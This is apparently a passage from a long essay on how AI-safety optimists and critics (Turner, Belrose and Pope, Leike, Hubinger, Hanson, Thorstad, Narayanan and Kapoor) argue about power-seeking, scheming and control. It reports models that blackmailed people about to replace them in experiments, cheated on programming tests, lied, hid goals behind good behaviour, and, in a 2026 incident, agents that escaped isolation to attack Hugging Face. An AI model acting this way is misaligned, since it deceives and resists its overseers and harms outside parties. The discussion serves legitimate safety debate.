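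Shah put the chance of doom at 70% if AI did improve in a sudden jump, though he was much less sure of this number. This is consistent with his overall estimate of 10% only if he thought the chance of a jump was below about 14%, the point at which a jump would account for the whole 10%.

Shah also doubted that AI systems would work as the classic arguments describe, with a goal, a separate model of the world, and a search for actions that serve the goal. Systems trained by reinforcement learning looked to him like a collection of habits that tend to earn reward. He added that people don't fully pursue the supposedly universal sub-goals either, and that others can persuade them to adopt new goals.

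Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. He listed several "saving throws", any one of which would prevent disaster. There might be no problem, a little effort might be enough to solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. In an invented example, four independent saving throws that each have a 45% chance of working would all fail about 9% of the time. Sceptics such as Michael Shermer also argue that disaster requires many things to go wrong, but Christiano still thought the risk was large enough to spend his career on.

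Gleave gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view would suggest. His reason for working on safety was instead that some organisations were trying hard to build general AI, success would transform the world, and the field was not putting enough effort into making its systems reliable.

Bergal (2020) noticed in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that much of this reasoning was not technical. Expertise in machine learning doesn't help much in predicting whether a company will repair a faulty system or patch it and release it again, because that is a question about institutions. Shah said historical case studies could change his mind.

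The interviews show that people can work in the field without becoming very worried. They don't show that immersion made these researchers less worried, because they don't record what each believed earlier. An exchange about one interview also hints at social pressure. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019) described Shah's 90% estimate of the chance that AI will be safe as unusually large. A reader on the Alignment Forum objected that she had given no evidence for this, and worried that such remarks would lead people to adopt a high estimate of the risk because they thought everyone important had one.

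Shah and Gleave both told the interviewers that they wished they understood other researchers' views better. Christiano thought that most people in effective altruism who had tried to understand MIRI's pessimism still didn't. Many insiders would therefore have failed the test of understanding that outsiders must pass to count as informed.

### What Turner's theorems prove

Alexander Turner helped develop one of the arguments he later criticised. Some sceptics, including Yann LeCun, had suggested that people who feared power-seeking machines were projecting human instincts onto them. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show mathematically that the tendency to seek power does not depend on instincts. Shah was a co-author.

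The theorems describe an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward over time. Turner and his co-authors define the agent's power in a state as roughly the reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, so it has more power.

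Most reward functions favour staying switched on because an agent that stays on can reach more final states. For example, shutdown might lead to one final state, while an agent that stays on can settle in any of three others. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these four states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so staying on is optimal in the other three-quarters.

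The theorems extend this idea to more complicated environments. If the options on one side include a copy of all the options on the other, at least half of the deals favour the side with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the figure to at least three-quarters in one small example. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

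These results are weak evidence about real AI, because developers don't choose rewards at random and a trained network is not an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when real systems might seek power, and they left extending the theory to trained systems for future work. The sequel partly did this by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes.

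Another researcher had warned Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to think about. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that he had been very wrong and that ignoring the warning had made his work much less useful. Philosophers such as David Thorstad have criticised the theorems from outside the field. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a "kernel of truth" in the idea, and argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

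### What Turner now rejects

In March 2024 Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo he had written for a retreat. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited his two papers on power-seeking. He said that a confusion about reward had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving such theorems, though he did not withdraw the mathematics.

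Turner blames the confusion partly on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which says that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He replies that in modern methods reward is a number that controls how strongly each example changes the network. A network can earn high rewards in training without having reward as its goal. The best counterargument he knows is that human brains also learn by reinforcement, and people often come to care about something close to their own reward.

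He mainly criticizes an argument from a report by Joe Carlsmith for expecting AI systems to scheme. According to the argument, an AI needs fairly specific goals to behave well in training without scheming, while a schemer can behave well with almost any goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the counting argument to a network learning to add four-digit numbers. Each sum has about 20,000 possible answers. Nearly every function that fits the training examples gives wrong answers to new sums, because the examples don't constrain its answers to other problems. By this reasoning, training should almost never produce a network that can add. But networks do learn to add, so counting the possible functions is a poor way to predict what training will produce.

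Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions was invalid but said he had never meant to do it. He said he had been counting the settings of a network's parameters, or using a mathematical measure of simplicity. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them. If Turner is right, nobody can use such a count to show that scheming is unlikely either. Turner says he is removing a reason for worry, not arguing that alignment is easy.

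He still worried that people might turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects, that companies might feel pressure to automate their decisions, and that states might misuse AI. He also worried that wealth and power might concentrate around automated systems that outsiders can't inspect. By September 2024 he no longer felt very pessimistic about technical alignment and thought most of the remaining risk came from misuse.

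Turner's memo was mostly about systems that learn from text and then receive only light reinforcement. It did not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. A reader asked what would happen if developers trained an AI for a very long time, rewarding only results, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many different situations. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". His objection to the counting argument still holds, but this exception is a large one because reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of how companies build their leading models.

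Turner's views moved away from the safety community's, so absorption into that community doesn't explain the change. He says reading Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster made him more optimistic, because the arguments seemed so vague.

### The case that AI is easy to control

In late 2023 Belrose and Pope published *AI is easy to control*, an essay that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1%. Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, whose *The conscience of AI* gives his own estimate of "pure AI doom" as less than 1%.

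Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot edit a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. Even these crude methods work fairly well, since most people absorb their culture's values and behave decently.

AI developers have much better tools. They can read and change every connection in a network, and a procedure called gradient descent calculates how to adjust each one to make the desired behaviour more likely. Developers choose everything the system sees. They can test it thousands of times in simulated situations and erase its memory after each test, so that it can't adapt from one test to the next. They also set the rewards, which in humans come from innate drives that evolved.

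The essay's most ambitious claim is that gradient descent will remove an AI's secret plans. A plot to kill people would use part of the AI's network, and Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent will reuse that part to improve performance.

Steven Byrnes, who was much more pessimistic, wrote the longest reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He accepted that developers can see all of a network's connections, but pointed out that seeing them doesn't explain what the network does. An aircraft designer could probably explain an odd tilt quite quickly, but it might take decades of work to explain why a language model reliably writes "apple" where someone expected "banana". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* makes the same objection and adds that interpretability research is slow.

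Byrnes also thought the comparison with children overstated parents' influence. In his view, most children become decent adults because evolution gave them drives such as compassion, and nobody knows how to write those drives down for a machine.

His main objection was that the essay assumes future AI will resemble today's language models. He expected something more like a brain, which changes its own connections as it thinks. A person who works out an idea in bed gets up with a slightly different brain, so yesterday's tests were run on a slightly different system. People can also keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and thinking about other things doesn't erase it. Belrose flatly denied that the argument depended on language models. She thought it applied to nearly any system whose developers adjust its internals directly.

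The claim about secret plans is doubtful even for language models. Gradient descent changes a network to improve its score, and a system that plots but does every training task perfectly has no mistakes to correct. Training should tend to remove plotting that takes up capacity the network could use to improve its score, but it might not remove plotting that takes up almost no capacity or gives the system a reason to try harder at its tasks. Nobody has measured which happens in the kind of capable schemer that worries insiders.

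Byrnes also argued that people might build a dangerous AI even if they knew how to build a safe one. Some would want an AI with strong goals because it might win a war or make money, and a few would build one just to see what happened. He did not think anyone could consider all this carefully and still put the risk of takeover as low as 1%. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* thought people might control weak systems well and use them to help align stronger ones, but that an estimate below 1% was too confident without a concrete plan for doing so.

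Belrose and Pope make a good case that developers have better tools for controlling AI than parents have for controlling children. But parents never have to control a child who can outwit every adult, so this advantage doesn't show that developers' tools will be good enough.

### Two views from Anthropic

Jan Leike, who had asked Scott Aaronson whether he would consider working at OpenAI, was already hopeful about alignment when he worked there. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his approach to alignment was "pretty likely going to work". By early 2025, when he was at Anthropic, he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about his concerns. Companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied or, in experiments, blackmailed people who were about to replace them.

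In *Alignment is not solved*, published in early 2026, Leike wrote that the memo had not aged well and that he was more optimistic than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated audits. One AI model tries to get another to misbehave, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone, and a third model judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better than Opus 4 had in May. After his team added some training examples aimed at problems such as blackmail, their rate fell to essentially zero.

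A model might do well on an audit because it recognises it is being tested. Leike's team found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests. When they removed that data, the model became less aware of tests and less misaligned, so he thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He still calls the audits very imperfect.

Leike thinks the hard problem begins when people can no longer understand what the models are doing. He plans to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as his own team, check its work while they can still follow it, and let it solve the rest. A reader objected that scientists correct one another's mistakes because they make different ones, but thousands of copies of one model might all make the same subtle error, with nobody independent to catch it.

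Hubinger, who works at the same company, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025 and thanked Leike for comments on it. Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, and he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person. But he thinks researchers have so far faced only easy versions of the alignment problem, because people can read what today's models write and see when something is wrong.

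At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the probabilities of three ways training might go catastrophically wrong. He gave 5–10% to models becoming misaligned just from learning to predict text, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out a malicious character that the model had picked up from its training text, and he did not announce a new number for that risk.

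Hubinger's highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. An AI learns to do such a job well by gathering money and influence and staying in operation. With enough of this training, it may develop lasting goals of its own and hide them behind good behaviour, as in deceptive alignment. He thinks developers have barely started this kind of training but are clearly moving towards it, so the success of current models doesn't reassure him much.

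Turner and Hubinger disagreed sharply about counting arguments, but both think that learning to predict text is unlikely to produce a schemer, and both see danger in training a system to pursue goals over long periods. How worried to be therefore depends largely on how developers will train the most capable systems. Leike and Hubinger also differ, and where they work doesn't explain it, since both are at Anthropic and had access to much the same evidence.

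### Other changes of mind, and the incidents of 2026

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports two larger changes. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of AI extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In December 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over.

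Others stayed worried. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, said that methods for supervising stronger systems had worked better than he expected. But he thinks a lot will break down once models are far more capable than people, and that the risk depends heavily on how hard the world tries to reduce it. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

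All of these statements came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, so they don't show how the attack affected anyone's views. The attack fits Shah's prediction that AI would fail in ways that fell far short of extinction. He also predicted that people would learn from early failures instead of patching the system and carrying on. OpenAI paused some of its training, which slightly supports that prediction, but pausing doesn't fix the problem. The attack also shows a limit of audits like Leike's, since a model that behaves well alone might behave differently among hundreds of other agents.

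### Scoring the optimists

| Person | Belief | Vocabulary | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Low for the field in 2019; earlier view unclear | Fluent | Stayed in safety research |
| Christiano | About a 10% loss of the future's value; earlier view unclear | Fluent | Worked on safety throughout |
| Gleave | Unconvinced by the traditional case; earlier view unclear | Fluent | Worked on safety anyway |
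| Turner | Much less worried than before | Fluent, but rejects several terms | Kept writing for the community |
| Belrose and Pope | About 1% or less; earlier view unclear | Fluent | Argued on its forums; Pope was at a university |
| Leike | Hopeful, then nervous, then more hopeful than before | Unchanged | Moved from OpenAI to Anthropic |
| Hubinger | Less worried about one risk, still worried overall | Unchanged | Stayed at Anthropic |
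| Dalrymple | Much less worried than before | No clear change | Stayed at a government agency |
| Garriga-Alonso | Thinks current methods will be enough | Still uses the field's terms | Left his safety job |

We would expect these researchers to become less worried while keeping their vocabulary, their forums and often their jobs. Turner fits this best, although he objects to some of the vocabulary because he thinks a word like "reward" makes people assume an AI will want the thing it names. Shah later joined Google DeepMind's technical safety team, according to 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, but without an earlier estimate from him we can't say that his belief changed.

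Garriga-Alonso is an exception to the pattern, and the exception is relevant to filtering because people who decide that the problem is nearly solved have little reason to keep working on it or writing about it for years. The optimists who remain in the field are mostly those who still see enough risk to justify the work. A survey of safety researchers would therefore miss some of the people whom immersion made least worried.

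### Do insiders get a better hearing?

The community listens to its own critics. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2024), the forum's audio feed for selected and widely read posts, included Turner's memo. Byrnes wrote thousands of words in reply to Belrose and Pope, and Belrose, Greenblatt and several other researchers commented on his post. The AI Futures Project, which is far more worried than Leike, tells its readers that it is important to pay attention to his views.

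Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky years earlier, told AI Impacts that his criticisms had "just been sitting and waiting" for an answer. He thought the community rushed to answer careless conference remarks by famous people but neglected its most thoughtful long-standing critics. If he is right, fame helps a critic get an answer at least as much as membership in the community does.

Insiders' arguments don't always get careful attention either. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* opens with its writer admitting to having only skimmed the essay, and Turner himself dismissed a fellow researcher's good objection for years.

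The closest comparison is between Turner and Thorstad, who both deny that we can learn much about real AI from the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad did get a serious, detailed reply, in a paper that tries to repair the argument. But readers have a good reason to give Turner's verdict extra weight, regardless of his social ties, because he proved the theorems and had more to gain from defending them than from calling them irrelevant.

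## Robin Hanson and David Thorstad: long engagement without conversion

Robin Hanson and David Thorstad have each argued with the AI safety community for years, often within its own circles, without accepting its conclusion. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 on Hanson's own blog. Thorstad, a philosopher, began criticising the case for AI risk while in an Oxford post funded largely by effective altruists. Their cases are evidence that learning the community's language and spending time with its members are not enough to convert a critic.

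### The debate on Hanson's blog

The community first gathered on the blog of Hanson, one of its best-known critics. He started the blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006 with backing from Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily, and most of the essays on rationality that Karnofsky later read first appeared there. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his writing to a new site, LessWrong, and many readers went with him.

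In late 2008 the two men argued there about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, which begins with a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that, over weeks or hours, the AI would become so much cleverer than anything else that it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

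Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Luke Muehlhauser then asked Kaj Sotala to write a summary, and MIRI published the collected exchange as a book in 2013. The book, which runs to more than 700 pages, gave MIRI's own readers Hanson's arguments against its founder's view.

Hanson's main objection was to the word "local". Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a new reader, summarises Hanson's view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Many people invent and improve technologies, and each technology helps others invent the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. A firm with a better tool usually sells it, or its rivals copy it, so the whole economy grows and no single firm gets far ahead. Hanson thought intelligence was similarly a large stock of useful knowledge and methods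 with no single trick behind it, so an AI that found one good improvement would still lack thousands of others that the rest of the world had.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools were so good at improving one another that it expected to take over the world. The nearest real example he could find was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who tried to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The tools were excellent and other people copied them, but they did not make Engelbart's team dominant.

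Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the most important part, the human brain. An AI could rewrite the part that does the designing, so each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, but people have been to the Moon. Hanson attributed more of that success to culture, which lets people share and accumulate what they learn. On his account, the advantage belongs to a whole society, and one very clever member can't keep it for themselves.

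Hanson had already worked out a theory of economic history in which growth jumps from one steady rate to a much faster one. The world economy doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years under industry. If the next jump is similar, he calculated, the economy could double in a week to a month. He expected the cause to be emulations, copies of human minds running on computers, and later wrote a book about them. So the two men disagreed less about how fast the world might change than about whether one AI would outpace everyone else.

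### How their forecasts have held up

Both men were wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other human-level AI, and he admired Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense knowledge into a computer. Language models instead picked up much of that knowledge from text.

Yudkowsky thought a small team with the right insight might be enough, but the leading models need enormous data centres. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrote that Yudkowsky had greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with simply using more resources. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had suggested to Hanson. This doesn't help Hanson's case much, since he hadn't predicted it either.

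They would probably still disagree about which view recent progress supports. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a great many small changes, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Others reply that the basic design of these models was one simple idea, and that most of the other gains came from computing power. Several companies now have models of similar strength, as Hanson would expect. But Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about what happens once AI does nearly all the work of improving AI, and that has not happened yet.

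### What Hanson conceded

Hanson returned to the subject in essays in spring 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He accepted that AI would probably do almost all jobs eventually, and that artificial minds might develop values their makers would dislike. But he thought a sudden takeover required an unlikely combination of events. One system would have to find a way to improve itself that nobody else had found, get better at a very wide range of tasks, and acquire dangerous goals, all before its owners noticed and stopped it.

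He did take the possibility seriously enough to propose that AI developers carry insurance and pay extra damages for accidents that came close to such a takeover. The rest of the fear seemed to him to be mostly fear of the future. Each generation's values would have shocked its ancestors, and he thought of AIs as another generation of descendants.

Hanson describes a future in which machines with strange values do most of the work and perhaps make most of the decisions. An insider may feel that this concedes nearly everything, but Hanson does not regard such a future as a catastrophe if it comes about gradually and fairly peacefully. This part of the dispute is about what people should want, so no experiment on AI systems could settle it.

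In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, a podcaster who is very worried about AI, and still rejected the claim that AI was likely to cause extinction soon. By then he was writing more about falling birth rates and cultures drifting towards harmful values. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira says that most guests' positions are compact enough for him to prepare for quickly. He describes Hanson's as a "reinforced lattice" of connected beliefs, in which Hanson would answer a question about one belief by citing a study that supported another.

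### Thorstad and the singularity

Thorstad went to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020, when the philosopher Hilary Greaves directed it. The job included work on longtermism, the view that making the far future go well should be a moral priority. In 2025 he told Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that at first it had been "mostly a job". He is now an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University.

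His first target was the singularity hypothesis, which resembles foom but does not require a single AI to pull far ahead of the others. It holds that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are vastly more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) shows how strong this claim can be. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. To warn about such curves, Thorstad cites a 1960 model which predicted that the world's population, now about 8 billion, would become infinite by 2026.

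One of his reasons for doubt is that improvements become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. In computing, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold.

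Hardware also faces physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, packing more of them together creates heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. One slow step can also limit overall speed. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, no improvement to the rest will make the program more than ten times faster.

Finally, large gains in hardware seem to produce small gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

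The chess result depends on the scale, though. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, where a lead of 400 means an expected score of about ten to one and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one. So a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad could reply that chess odds don't measure intelligence either, but then linear gains in Elo points don't show that intelligence grows slowly.

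He is more convincing when he criticizes the other side's arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers had claimed that a more intelligent designer always builds a proportionately more intelligent system, citing little more than the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. This is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's model assumed that computers had doubled in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort had risen enormously.

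Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so the past two years of progress don't by themselves refute him.

### Replies from defenders

Harris's *Summary* (2024) presented the paper to the Effective Altruism Forum, where several insiders objected. Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, wrote that standard economic models predict accelerating growth if AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers, even though the models assume that ideas get harder to find.

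An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the speed at which the AI does research. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes nine, and the one after that takes less than seven. An endless series of such doublings would take only 48 months in total. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the times are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down because the problems get harder faster than research speeds up.

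Thorstad had overlooked this in a blog post about the paper, writing that if each doubling was harder than the last, the pace would steadily slow even with AI doing all the research. A reader of Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper pointed out the mistake and noted that the paper avoids it. Thorstad told Sevilla that diminishing returns were of course not decisive, but were one of several reasons to demand a strong argument from the other side.

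He also told Sevilla that his paper was not about economic growth, and that Epoch should publish such claims in leading economics journals and hire economists to do the work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had argued against spending time on this because he expected economists to reject the premise as crazy and to have little to teach people like him. He and Greenblatt each wanted to have the argument in a venue the other did not value much.

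Another commenter, RobertM, asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion actually happening. It would help to measure how much AI improves for a given increase in research effort, because that would show which of the two invented series is closer to the truth.

A reader of Kruus's summary asked why an explosion would need to last more than a few days. Thorstad answered that without sustained growth the result would be impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader thought the break would come as soon as people were no longer the smartest agents and lost control of their fate. The reader's threshold is closer to the one that matters for AI risk, because an AI would not have to be a thousand times more intelligent than people to overpower them.

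Thorstad accepts that newer arguments for AI risk don't rely on the singularity hypothesis. He thinks this leaves more to prove, because slower progress gives people time to react and a weaker AI may be unable to cause a permanent catastrophe. He told Haimes that the hypothesis was already losing popularity when he wrote about it. He chose it because philosophers as good as Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it at length, which made it the only argument he thought was developed enough to answer.

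### Would an AI rather count sheep?

Thorstad's other main target is the claim that AI systems will seek power. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So even if power is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that an AI would seize it, let alone want enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

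Some people thought Alexander Turner's theorems could fill this gap. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges to such theorems, and the 2026 paper focuses on three of them.

Thorstad's simplest objection is that the power-seeking theorems address the wrong step. They suggest that an AI would avoid being switched off, which helps explain why people might fail to stop a hostile system, but they don't show that the system would be hostile. In the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and even an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek power in that sense.

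Thorstad also challenges Turner's argument by applying its counting to a modified example. In the original, which had four final states, staying on was usually best because it led to three of them and shutdown led to only one. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a region the AI can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains nine states, it holds the best of the 12 states in three-quarters of cases. By the same reasoning, most AIs would choose to go there.

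If this is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. A defender will say that a clever AI would see that all nine states were much the same and would not be fooled. Thorstad agrees, but he wanted to see the defender's assumptions about what the AI cares about, and he points out that this reply depends on them rather than on counting states.

Thorstad's last challenge is about how an AI gets its goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to commit a crime. Most ways of shuffling his preferences would then favour a crime, but his upbringing did not shuffle them at random. He argues that training does not set an AI's goals at random either. Turner has come to a similar view of his own theorems.

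Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that training will probably produce acceptable goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can describe the right action without taking it. The models that blackmailed people in experiments could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong. The conversation is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, though Thorstad's objections do show that the theorems don't establish the danger.

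### Whether either man was an outsider

Hanson had tenure and didn't depend on the community for his living. But in 2008 his blog was the community's main meeting place, so many of his most engaged readers were early members. Open Philanthropy also funded his research on AI scenarios in 2016. He was at least partly an insider for years, and he helped create the setting where the vocabulary developed.

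Thorstad's affiliation changed before he published anything on AI risk. He held a post at an Oxford institute that studied how to do the most good in general. It was not strictly an AI safety organisation, but its donors came from the same circles. He has also had grants from Open Philanthropy and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and has spoken at many effective altruist conferences. He can state his opponents' arguments in more formal detail than many of them would. Since he moved to Vanderbilt, his job no longer depends on the community, although some of his funding still comes from it.

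Hanson and Thorstad both moved much closer to insiders in vocabulary and affiliation, but not in belief. Their two cases can't show how often this happens, because critics who stay in an argument for years are unusual.

### What may have kept them apart

Nobody has tested why Hanson and Thorstad held out, so any explanation is an inference from their careers. Tenure doesn't seem to explain Thorstad's case, since he didn't have it when he spoke to Haimes in October 2025. He said that being untenured made him reluctant to comment on an agreement the Trump administration had offered his university, but he was still willing to criticise the people who gave him grants. A university post may help by giving a critic somewhere else to belong, but Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak had such posts too and moved further towards the community's view.

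Both men also brought earlier commitments to the argument. Hanson already had a theory of growth that predicted what a transition to machine intelligence would look like. Each new claim about AI had to fit his large set of beliefs about economics and history, which may have kept him from accepting weak arguments, and perhaps good ones too. Thorstad's commitment is moral. He told Haimes that many people still live on less than $2 a day and that "feed the hungry, heal the sick" should come first. He has been finishing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which combines many modest objections to putting the far future first.

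Thorstad's separate academic readership may matter most in his case. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that almost all his academic readers have less confidence than he does in many of the claims he criticises. An editor at a leading philosophy journal rejected his paper on power-seeking, judging the arguments it attacked too poor to deserve a reply and worrying that a rebuttal would make them look respectable. A referee for another paper complained that Thorstad had been too soft on effective altruists, and he changed the wording.

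Thorstad has spent years among philosophers who mostly think the case for AI risk is weak, and absorbing their views may also have kept him calm about it. That would not make his arguments any worse.

His standards for which arguments he will answer also keep him at a distance. He told Haimes that people often ask why he hasn't answered some forum post or chat, and that he would like them to write a proper paper first. He had written only two papers on AI risk because he thought only two of the arguments had reached that level. This spares him the endless reading that other critics complain about, but it means he has mostly answered the arguments that philosophers found respectable, which may not be the ones that persuade insiders.

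Funding from the community has not changed his conclusion. He praises effective altruists for seeking out people who think they are wrong, and says this is why they have funded him and invited him to speak. That is to their credit, but it also means they were paying him to disagree, which gave him little reason to stop.

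## Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Melanie Mitchell: critics based in other fields

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Melanie Mitchell had jobs and readers outside the AI safety community before they became prominent critics of AI risk. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. Mitchell studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute. Robin Hanson and David Thorstad did much of their arguing in places the community had built or paid for. Narayanan, Kapoor and Mitchell had less reason to argue there, so they are better candidates for informed outsiders.

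### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems build their own successors. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have compared the two ever since.

The essay separates inventing an AI method, building something useful with it, and getting people to adopt the result. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses software as an example. A language model is a method, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people may change how they get software altogether. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes few of these limits.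 For example, a hospital with a better model still has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

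These figures are good evidence that people can have a technology for some time without using it much, but weaker evidence about AI risk, because an AI company can use its newest model for its own research the day the model is ready. If the danger begins inside that company, slow adoption by hospitals won't delay it.

### Controlling something cleverer than its owners

Their argument about safety is mostly separate. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the essay divides intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it. It argues that people decide how much power to give a capable system, so they don't have to be as clever as the system to control it.

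For example, a company could let an AI prepare payments but require two employees to approve any above $1,000. The AI might understand finance far better than either employee and still be unable to send those payments without their approval. Engineers already use similar methods, such as monitoring a system and limiting its access to what it needs. The guide claims that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

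Insiders reply that a clever enough system could deceive the two employees or find a flaw in the payment software. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and they expect that an AI will have to do small jobs well before anyone trusts it with large ones. But an AI that was trying to get a large job would have a reason to do the small ones well.

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of their claim, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that carried it out. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that OpenAI had implemented ordinary precautions badly. But their argument depends on companies taking such precautions reliably, and OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, had failed to.

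### Resilience or non-proliferation

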